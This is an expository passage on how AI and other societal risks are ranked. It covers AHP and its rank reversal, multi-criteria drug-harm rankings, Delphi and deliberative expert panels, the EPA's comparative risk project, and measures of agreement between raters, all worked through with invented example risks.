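The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) gets both scores and weights from pairwise comparison. Thomas Saaty, who set it out in a 1980 book, had judges state how many times more important one item is than another. On his scale, 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with even numbers for cases in between. If physical harm gets a 3 against harm to rights, harm to rights automatically gets 1/3 against physical harm.

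The answers fill a square table with one row and one column for each item. If a judge is perfectly consistent, every column contains the weights, up to a multiplier, so one column is enough. Real judges aren't consistent. One might say that physical harm matters twice as much as economic loss and economic loss twice as much as rights, but physical harm only three times as much as rights, when consistency would require four. Saaty uses the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the table. A computer finds it by squaring the table repeatedly and adding up each row. For this judge, the weights are 0.54 for physical harm, 0.30 for economic loss and 0.16 for rights.

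The scaling factor, λ, also measures consistency. It equals the number of items, *n*, for a perfectly consistent judge and is larger for anyone else. The consistency index is (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1), and dividing it by the average index of randomly filled tables gives the consistency ratio. Saaty's rule of thumb is to accept a ratio below 0.10 and otherwise ask the judge to reconsider. The judge in the example has a ratio of about 0.01.

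In a full AHP, judges compare every pair of criteria, then every pair of risks under each criterion. Five risks and three criteria require 33 comparisons, but 24 risks and 16 criteria require 4,536.

The scale stops at 9, which seriously limits its use for AI risks. E's expected loss is about 278 times that of A, the benefits chatbot. Suppose a judge knows all five expected losses and rounds each ratio to the nearest number on the scale. E gets a 9 against each of the others, and C gets a 4 against B, a 5 against D and a 9 against A. The resulting weights are 0.66 for E, 0.19 for C, 0.07 for B, 0.06 for D and 0.03 for A. These weights rank the risks correctly but make E only about 26 times as bad as A.

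This judge's consistency ratio is 0.16, so a perfectly informed person who answers as accurately as the scale allows fails the test. The inconsistency arises because the scale stops at 9. If C is 9 times as bad as A, and E is 9 times as bad as C, then E is 81 times as bad as A, which the judge can't report. To pass, the judge would have to report smaller differences than the true ones.

### Rank reversal

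Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the best-known drawback of AHP. Belton and Gear first drew attention to it in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983). The table shows the effect with three AI risks and three equally important criteria. The numbers in the criterion columns are relative sizes, so voice-clone fraud is nine times as bad as the hiring tool on money lost.

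| Risk | Money lost | Rights | Distress | Overall share | Share after video-clone fraud joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 9 | 1 | 9 | 47% | 29% |
| Hiring tool | 1 | 9 | 8 | 45% | 37% |
| Benefits chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 6% |
| Video-clone fraud | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 29% |

In the original version of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), adding a risk to the list can change the order of the risks already on it. Suppose voice-clone fraud ranks first, ahead of a hiring tool. Adding video-clone fraud, which is equally bad on every criterion, can move the hiring tool ahead of both frauds because AHP divides 100% of each criterion among the listed risks. The two frauds have to split the share for money lost, while the hiring tool still leads alone on rights.

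One of two replies from Saaty and his co-authors is that some reversals are legitimate. Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* argued that people break the rule that a new option shouldn't change the order of the old ones, for example when scarcity matters. This is a fair point about paintings, since one may be less attractive once a copy exists, but it doesn't carry over to harms. A person who loses $10,000 to a voice-cloning scam loses no less when criminals also clone faces.

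The other reply is a technical fix, the "ideal mode" that Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) point to in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*. It divides each number by the largest on its criterion instead of by the total. Voice-clone fraud then scores 2.11 and the hiring tool 2.00, with or without the copy. But the fix fails if a new risk sets a new maximum. Adding an investment scam that costs twice as much as voice-clone fraud and is otherwise as mild as the chatbot lowers voice-clone fraud to 1.61 and the hiring tool to 1.94, which reverses their order.

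The first panel made this mistake when it added the pandemic agent without changing its weights. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, traced the problem to the assumption that judges can weight the criteria independently of the options being compared, and called the resulting rankings arbitrary. Swing weights avoid the problem if the panel resets them whenever the list changes, because they refer to the worst risk on each criterion. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the milder position that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations it suits. The method doesn't seem suited to a list of AI harms that keeps growing and whose entries people can split or merge.

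### The British drug rankings

The best-known ranking of harms by these methods concerns drugs, and the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and three co-authors published a first version in 2007. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (Dubljević, 2018) reports that British experts rated drugs from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) for physical harm, dependence and social harm. The researchers analysed answers from 29 experts and gave them to 16 experts, who met to settle the ratings. Each dimension had three parts, and a drug's score was the plain average of all nine. Heroin scored highest, at 2.5, and khat, a chewed stimulant leaf, scored lowest, at 0.8. Alcohol came about fifth, according to the Transnational Institute's *Estimating drug harms*, ahead of several illegal drugs. In late 2009 the home secretary dismissed Nutt as a government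 adviser over his views on drug harms.

Critics had objected to the choice of criteria and the lack of weights in Nutt's earlier drug ranking, so he tried again with MCDA. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports the results. The government's advisory council had already chosen 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. In June 2010, members of a new independent committee that Nutt had founded met with two outside specialists for one day and scored 20 drugs on each criterion in open discussion. That required 320 scores, or one every minute and a half if they spent eight hours only on scoring.

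The experts then set swing weights. Among the physical harms to users, they cared most about deaths that drugs cause indirectly, such as those from lung cancer and road accidents. They gave this criterion a swing weight of 100 and direct lethality a swing weight of 80. After comparing the groups of criteria, they put 46% of the total weight on harm to users and 54% on harm to others. Economic cost had the largest single weight, 12.8%, and damage to communities the smallest, 3.2%.

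Alcohol had the highest harm score, 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and magic mushrooms 6. The scores barely correlated (0.04) with the classes in British drug law.

Nutt and colleagues checked some of the scores against outside data. For five drugs, the lethality scores correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with figures from death certificates, and the dependence scores correlated at 0.95 with an American survey. Five drugs is a small sample, but it is more validation than any ranking of AI risks has had. The researchers acknowledged that the weights can't be tested in this way. They could only show that small changes to the weights wouldn't alter the top result, since crack would overtake alcohol only if harm to users had nearly 70% of the weight.

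### What the critics objected to

The main objections come from the drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, and no change of weights could answer them. One is that the totals mix units. The panel scored harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for the whole country. Tobacco and GHB, a party drug, both got 37 for harm to each user, and tobacco's total was 26 to GHB's 19. But Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only 50,000 GHB users, so tobacco's total harm should be far more than a third larger than GHB's. A panel on AI could easily do the same, for instance by scoring D on how badly the tool treats each applicant and B on all the money that fraudsters steal.

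They also object to adding scores, which makes sense only if the value of a score on one criterion doesn't depend on the others. Dependence on a drug breaks this rule. A harmless substance that people can't stop using would be like water, and a deadly one that nobody wants would be like arsenic. Only the combination of dependence and harm is a serious problem, but a sum gives points for each separately.

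Caulkins and colleagues' broadest objection is that governments choose between policies, not between drugs. Alcohol's total score would matter if a government could remove all the harms of one drug, but a ban wouldn't remove alcohol's harms and would create new ones. Many of the harms on the list, such as the cost of prisons, depend on the law as well as the chemical. Any cut-off score between 27 and 54 would ban crack and allow powder cocaine, from which people can easily make crack. Caulkins and colleagues suggest showing officials a table of harms instead of a total, with separate rows for the same drug under different laws. For AI, this would mean one row for voice-clone fraud today and another for the same fraud if banks had to call customers back before large transfers.

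Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) summarises the exchange that followed. Nutt accepted that the 2007 model was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". He added that the law already puts each drug in a single class, so politicians are used to one-dimensional judgments. Caulkins and colleagues replied that needing to simplify doesn't make a flawed simplification sound. Two Canadian researchers, Fischer and Kendall, sided with Nutt, arguing that governments were ignoring evidence altogether and that even a crude scale would be a great improvement.

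Nutt's defence works for a modest claim. If a government says that its drug classes reflect harm, a rough ranking is enough to show that they don't. The ranking doesn't support a decision to ban or permit any particular drug, and the critics are right about that use. MCDA can also compare policies, though. Dubljević describes a later study in which experts scored four ways of regulating alcohol and cannabis, from a free market to prohibition, on 27 criteria and favoured state control for both.

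### Does a repeat study confirm the ranking?

Researchers in several countries have repeated the exercise. At a two-day American meeting in July 2024, 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria, adding withdrawal and legal consequences to the British list (Broman, 2026). Fentanyl came first with 90, and alcohol was fifth with 73. For the drugs that both studies covered, the American and British totals had a correlation of 0.87.

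This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Phillips, a co-author of the 2010 study, also ran the American meeting. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* notes that one senior author took part in all five earlier rankings, in Britain, the EU, Australia and New Zealand, and that this probably made them more alike. The panels could also share blind spots. Dubljević reports the criticism that khat scored low in 2007 because few British experts had seen its effects, which include oral cancer and addiction. AI harms to people outside the panelists' circles could score low for the same reason.

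The American panel responded to one of the objections by counting the number of users when it scored harm to them. Some members wanted to score severity and the number of users separately. Phillips told them that earlier panels had considered both. The 2010 paper, however, describes the user criteria as measures of individual harm.

### MCDA and AI risks

*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI (2025)* is the clearest use of these methods on AI. It uses Saaty's scale to compare human and AI priorities. The researcher, at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, drew up a list of six challenges with help from ChatGPT, published sources and academics. Of 52 people on the researcher's email list, most of them academics, 44 completed a questionnaire with 15 comparisons. The researcher dropped six respondents whose answers were inconsistent, leaving 38. Four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and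 DedaAI) answered the same questions.

People and chatbots both ranked data privacy and security first. People ranked ethical considerations second and regulation third, with a weight of 17%, just ahead of economic disruption. The chatbots ranked economic disruption second and regulation last. People gave the lowest weight, 8.5%, to limited computing resources and infrastructure. The abstract, however, lists social and cultural resistance as the lowest for both groups.

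Part of the reason is that the list mixes obstacles to using AI, such as resistance to it and a lack of infrastructure, with harms from using it, such as privacy breaches and job losses, so "more important" could mean several things. The instructions also translated "strongly more important" as 5 in one example and 7 in the next. Four chatbots are too few to show what AI systems in general would answer, and their answers date from 2024.

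Fourteen of the 38 people had consistency ratios above Saaty's limit of 0.10, and two reached 0.26. One person scored a perfect 0.000 by entering 1 in every cell, which rates all the challenges as equally important, reasoning that any neglected challenge could become a disaster. The ratio measures whether a judge's answers fit together, so a judge who sees no differences passes most easily. The study also treats answers close to the group average as a sign of competence, though closeness shows only agreement.

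The study wasn't a full AHP, because it had no criteria. Participants weighed whole challenges against one another, so the study never separated facts from values, and that separation is the main reason to use MCDA. Ziosi and colleagues list MCDA among several decision methods, including cost–benefit analysis and decision trees, whose suitability for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable, however well it does on the others. In a weighted sum, enough low scores on other risks will offset a high one, so a model with an unacceptable risk can be accepted without anyone having decided that it should be. A panel that wants one unacceptable risk to rule out a model has to build in a veto before it starts scoring.

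## What do expert panels and structured discussion produce?

When Nutt's committee scored 20 drugs in one day of open discussion, a senior or confident member could have swayed the rest. Organisers have two main ways to limit that influence. In a Delphi study, the experts never meet and answer anonymously. In deliberative risk ranking, people talk, but they all read the same written facts and rank the risks privately before and after the discussion.

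### How a Delphi study works

The experts revise their answers after reading one another's reasons, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop moving.

Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with the majority or high-status colleagues. The rounds also remove artificial disagreement, such as when two people have read a definition differently or one of them has missed an argument, so any disagreement left at the end is more likely to be real.

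Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of E, the pandemic release, at 1 in 200, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200,000. After reading the others' reasons, the most worried expert moves to 1 in 1,000 and the least worried to 1 in 10,000. The highest estimate is now 10 times the lowest, down from 1,000 times. The median is still 1 in 2,000, but the mean has fallen by about 60%, because the most worried expert's original estimate accounted for most of it. The least worried expert now joins the other four in ranking E above C, the hospital attack, because E's expected loss exceeds C's at any probability above 1 in 25,000.

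A panel can agree on a risk's rank while its members disagree widely about the number behind it. Rounds of structured discussion can also lead experts to agree on a shared mistake, such as an error in a study they had all read.

### The study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues took their list from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people in their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, opened a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which 163 of 826 people invited completed the survey. This implies that about 109 of the 272 experts, or 40%, came through the form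 or the networks.

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) finished all three. In the later rounds they saw charts of the panel's ratings, the anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of the comments. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

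For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, since experts may otherwise interpret the labels differently. Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

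These are the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | below 10% |

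The order of these five isn't established. An expert who moves five of the 100 points up by one level changes their mean by 0.05, which is the gap between first and fifth. The study's summaries also differ. MIT's results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, names dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation as the most severe risks, while the paper's executive summary lists weapons and cyberattacks first and leaves out competitive dynamics.

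Mitigations cut mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, many times the gap between the top five. Under business as usual, competitive dynamics has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but mitigations reduce its chance to 7%. With mitigations, three risks in the table stay above 10%, along with environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

### What mean severity does to the five invented risks

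Mean severity can also rank risks very differently from expected loss. The next table applies the study's financial scale to the five invented risks, whose probabilities and losses are known. The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that a risk that never materialises counts as negligible (level 1).

| Risk | Chance of at least one incident in five years | Level if it happens | Mean severity |
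|---|---|---|---|
| A: benefits chatbot | over 99.9% | Substantial (3) | 3.00 |
| D: hiring tool | 99.5% | Substantial (3) | 2.99 |
| B: voice-clone fraud | 97% | Substantial (3) | 2.94 |
| C: hospital attack | 41% | Severe (4) | 2.23 |
| E: pandemic agent | 0.25% | Catastrophic (5) | 1.01 |

This ranking is the exact reverse of the benchmark order. Each level is only one point above the last but represents a loss at least a hundred times larger, so a near-certain loss of $2 million ranks above a small chance of losing $1 trillion. An expert who knew all the figures and filled in the form perfectly would still produce this ranking.

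The chance of catastrophe is more useful for finding the largest risks. By that measure, E ranks first and the other four tie at zero. In the published results, dangerous capabilities and weapons rank above power centralisation, competitive dynamics and false information on this measure, though the uncertainty ranges of all five overlap.

Even this measure is an average, and few of the experts may have given an answer close to it. A mean of 21.5% would result if everyone answered 21.5%, or if a quarter of the panel answered 80% and the rest 2%. The published interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%. If 100 to 120 experts rated the risk, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points among individual answers, more than the mean. Most experts therefore probably answered below 21.5%, and a minority answered far above it.

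Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so the severity ranking averages the ratings of a divided panel. The study tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, not on severity. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

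### Could 18 of 24 risks be that likely?

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even with mitigations. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest probability given to any single risk. The researchers didn't ask the experts for this joint probability, and they warn against reading the results as a prediction that a catastrophe is likely.

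The figures are less startling because the threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion in damage, far less than the human extinction some people imagine when they hear the word. The survey's first draft set the threshold at $10 billion, which testers said was too low because some estimates already put yearly damage from cybercrime above that.

Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts are specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than accurate forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but they defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues used one million, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show which group is right.

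### The same experts, a different order

The experts varied widely in their choices of top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. These percentages match 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people out of 213, although the paper reports that all 272 experts saw the question. The difference between first place and joint fourth is therefore 11 people. Three of the 24 entries concern false or manipulative information, so votes for that concern may have been split among them.

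Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect gaps in the severity scale, and that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient. Overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, which have no obvious place among the scale's ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, financial loss, toxic content, unequal treatment, and damage to rights, democracy and privacy.

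The severity ratings also came from different groups for different risks. For example, 68 people claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 120 in dangerous capabilities, so a tie between those two risks doesn't mean the same people thought them equally severe. The researchers add that experts may be especially worried about their own field, and if that effect is stronger in some fields, it changes the ranking.

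### Limits of the study

The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Of the experts who stated where they lived, 79% lived in Europe or North America. Nine worked at frontier AI companies, 12 in government and 102 at universities.

Besides its uneven anchors and the missing place for harm to AI systems, the severity scale has a gap. "Severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. The risk categories are also broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both C and E, so the study can't show whether a hospital attack or a pandemic release should come first, which is the kind of choice a government has to make.

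Little outside criticism seems to have appeared since the study came out in June 2026, but some panel members raised basic objections in their comments. One asked whether experts were supposed to rate all the harm that follows from an AI decision or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The expert's example was a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and delays their transplants. If the usual alternative is a blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, the formula's extra harm could be small. Two experts who agree on every fact could therefore rate such a risk very differently, depending on which harm they count.

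Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, so their ranking, like the drug rankings, shows which problems the panel thinks are large but not where money would do the most good.

### Deliberative risk ranking

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that puts more effort into the facts people receive. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) criticized earlier exercises for describing each risk differently, giving people materials that were hard to compare, and never checking whether another group would get the same result.

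In one method, experts first define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as the number of deaths or how well scientists understand the hazard. They then summarize each risk on a sheet, using the same layout for all of them. Participants, who may be members of the public, study the sheets and rank the risks alone. They discuss their rankings in a group, agree on a group ranking, and then rank the risks alone again to record any disagreement with the group.

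Participants rank the risks in two ways. In the holistic procedure, they put them in order after reading the sheets. In the multiattribute procedure, they state how much each attribute matters, and a calculation turns those weights into an order. Comparing the two orders is a useful check. Someone who gives unfairness a heavy weight but puts D, the hiring tool, last has to change the weight or the ranking, or find an attribute that the sheets left out.

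*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) describes a test in which 218 risk managers ranked 22 health and safety risks at a middle school invented for the purpose. The holistic and multiattribute rankings were reasonably consistent, for both individuals and groups. Participants reported high satisfaction with their groups' decision-making and with the resulting rankings.

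Individuals and groups also produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can happen because different weights often lead to the same order. The MCDA panel, for example, could set the weight on rights at 0.1 or 0.25 without changing the order of its three risks. Panels on AI may therefore be able to agree on a ranking even if their members never agree on how to weigh privacy against deaths.

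Agreement and consistency were both lower for a set of risks that the researchers called "high-variance". The term could mean that the risks were very uncertain or that they differed greatly from one another, and a list of AI harms probably has the same problem in either case.

Others have since used the method on harder subjects. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Henry Willis and others, found enough consistency, agreement and satisfaction to recommend the method for homeland security. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) explains how the US Department of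 Homeland Security adapted it to compare cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species.

Participants can be consistent, agree with each other and feel satisfied, and still be wrong. If a summary sheet gave E's yearly probability as 1 in 2,000, every group would start from that figure, so their agreement would partly reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the sheet. The school's designers could decide what its risks were, but nobody can do that for AI. A sheet for E would need a range, perhaps from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000, and participants would have to decide how to treat a risk that could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

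### Unfinished Business

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the best-known expert ranking of different kinds of harm. In 1986 its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked for a comparison of the risks that remained under existing controls, so that he could give the largest ones priority for limited money. About 75 senior managers and experts from across the agency compared 31 problems, from radon in homes to global warming. They published the result in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

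The experts ranked the environmental problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. They didn't weight or add the four rankings, so they avoided the disputes over weights that the drug rankings caused. They had little good data and filled the gaps with professional judgment.

In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), task force member Frederick Allen compared the group's rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 that covered 15 problems.

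| Problem | Place in public concern (of 15) | EPA experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed or medium to low |
| Pesticides on food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecosystems and welfare |

The agency's actual priorities and legal powers were closer to the public's order than to its own experts'.

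Allen's most obvious explanation was that the public had less information, but he also noted that the two groups were answering different questions. The experts counted harm across the whole country and ignored whether a risk was familiar, voluntary or under a person's control. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. People seem to have understood that the danger was local and may have thought it unfair to the few who lived near it. Friedman found the same pattern with terrorism three decades later.

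The public ranked global warming last, which Allen attributed to its distant effects, its diffuse causes, and how little most people had heard about it. The experts' view has held up far better, which is a reason not to simply defer to the public. People may similarly neglect AI risks that have no victims yet, although a panel of specialists could just as easily exaggerate them.

### What became of the EPA's ranking

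In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the agency's ranking of 31 environmental problems. The board called the project a landmark for comparing problems that different offices had always treated separately, but doubted many of the rankings. The list followed the wording of laws and the structure of the agency, so it compared pollutants with sources of pollution and with groups of people such as workers. It also left out the loss of habitats and genetic diversity, which the board considered very serious. A panel that bases its list of AI risks on a company's organisation chart could make the same mistake and miss harms that no team is responsible for.

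The advisers recommended that the EPA focus on the best opportunities for reducing risk, and budget accordingly wherever the law allowed. The law limited the agency's choices because Congress had set many of its tasks and deadlines. Konisky (1999) reports in *Comparative Risk Projects* that the 1987 study didn't immediately change public perceptions or shift the agency's resources.

The method spread anyway, and by 1999 all ten EPA regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed their own projects, according to Konisky. Early projects relied mostly on agency staff, but states increasingly brought in citizens, usually through advisory committees. Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* credits these changes with making the exercise more democratic and more closely tied to local values.

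One result from Vermont suggests that discussion can narrow the gap between experts and the public. An advisory committee of elected officials, business and environmental groups, scientists and members of the public ranked the state's health risks. It put indoor air pollution first and hazardous and radioactive waste eighth, close to the EPA experts' view and far from the polls. Discussion may not explain all of the difference from the polls, because the committee wasn't a random sample of residents and its question was narrower than the pollsters'. But the result shows that people outside the EPA didn't always rank risks as the polls did.

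### Experts, the public and the law on AI

Different groups also rank AI risks differently. The public's main fear in Moreira and colleagues' survey was that AI would get out of control. The nearest equivalent on Saeri and colleagues' list is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Experts gave this risk about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and it was not in the top five for either severity or concern. The wording may explain much of the difference, since "dangerous capabilities", which was in both top fives, also covers harm from AI that acts against people's wishes. The choice of labels could therefore make experts and the public appear to disagree.

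The AI Act provides a third ranking, which orders uses of AI instead of harms. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring software. For many other uses, it requires only disclosure. Of the five invented risks, D, the hiring tool, therefore gets the strictest treatment. The benefits chatbot needs only a notice that it is a machine, unless it also helps decide who receives benefits, which would make it high-risk. Companies must mark cloned voices as artificial, but fraudsters will ignore this rule.

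The Act's classes don't cover C and E, because nobody puts a hospital attack or a pandemic on the market. The Act deals with them through separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A hiring tool has a known seller and a known user, so a regulator can inspect it before it harms anyone. D's strict treatment therefore doesn't mean that lawmakers thought a biased hiring tool was worse than a pandemic. A legal class depends on what the law can regulate as well as on how bad the harm is, so a company that used the Act's classes as its list of priorities would put D first and leave out E.

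## Would other judges, or the same judges later, give the same ranking?

The ranking of AI risks depends on who ranks them and when. Experts, the public and lawmakers ranked them differently, partly because they were answering different questions. Judges also disagree when they answer the same question, and some give different answers a few months later.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two judges agree, but this share can be high by chance when most items belong in one category. Suppose two reviewers each label 95 of 100 AI incidents "minor" and five "serious". If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on about 90.5 incidents on average. If they agree on 92, their agreement is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible, which here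 is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered categories that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With linear weights, a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights, four times as much. Suppose one judge rates the severity of the invented risks A, D, B, C and E as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Kappa is 0.50 without weights, 0.72 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights, so a reader has to know the weights before comparing two kappas. Both sets of weights also assume that the steps on the scale are equal.

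Landis and Koch's widely used labels describe a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and were within one level on all but one. Their kappa was "moderate" with linear weights (0.58) and "substantial" with quadratic weights (0.73), so the label depended on the choice of weights.

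The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the judges or random error. If differences between the risks contribute a variance of 4, and the judges and random error add 1, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judges rate a list of similar risks, whose differences contribute a variance of only 0.25, it falls to 0.2, though the judges are no less careful. A high figure for a list that runs from chatbot errors to pandemics therefore doesn't show that judges can tell B (voice-clone fraud) from D (the hiring tool).

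Kendall's W measures how closely several judges' rankings agree. It adds up each item's ranks and compares the spread of the totals with the spread that identical rankings would produce, so W is 1 when all the rankings are the same. Suppose three judges know all the invented figures, but one ranks by expected loss, one by loss if the harm happens and one by likelihood. The totals for E, C, B, D and A are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, where identical rankings would give 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so W is only 0.11. No judge has made a mistake, so a low W can mean that the question was vague. Random rankings by four judges would have an average W of 0.25, and this average falls as judges are added, so W is hard to interpret without knowing the number of judges.

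### Ratings of risk and harm in health care

Health workers often rate how badly an error harmed a patient, which is similar to rating severity in a risk matrix. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* found that when Korean nurses used a standard scale, their agreement (kappa) was 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for its duration. The study attributes this low agreement to a lack of training.

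Using fewer categories does not necessarily make judges agree more. In *German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)*, 55 doctors, nurses, psychologists, social workers and pastoral carers rated how much risk bereavement posed to people. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa, was 0.58 with five levels and 0.545 with three. Merging levels hides small disagreements, but it also hides real differences and makes it easier to agree by chance. Agreement varied more by profession, with an alpha of 0.65 among doctors and 0.49 among pastoral carers.

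Matrices also make agreement harder because judges must agree on both likelihood and severity. If two judges choose the same likelihood band 70% of the time and, independently, the same severity band 70% of the time, they will choose the same cell 49% of the time.

Evidence on whether judges repeat their own ratings is mixed. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* tested a structured method for judging the risk of extremist violence. Raters' final judgments on two occasions had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.91, sample of 30). In *To trust or not to trust*, reviewers twice rated an AI system's answers to questions about cancer of the larynx. Kappa between each reviewer's two ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 for quality and from 0.29 to 0.53 for safety. Agreement between reviewers was also low, with a W of 0.24 for quality and 0.21 for safety.

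### Professionals who score software flaws

The most informative evidence comes from computer security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs the victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The scores fall into bands, from "low" (below 4) to "critical" (9 or more).

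Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from a set of eight. The study focused on three questions that experienced users had called difficult, so disagreement on the other questions is probably lower. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said that the attack came over the network and 30% said that it was local. When asked whether a flaw affects resources beyond the faulty component, about 60% said no and 40% said yes for each of the five flaws tested. With a 60–40 split, two randomly chosen users would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they answered by tossing coins.

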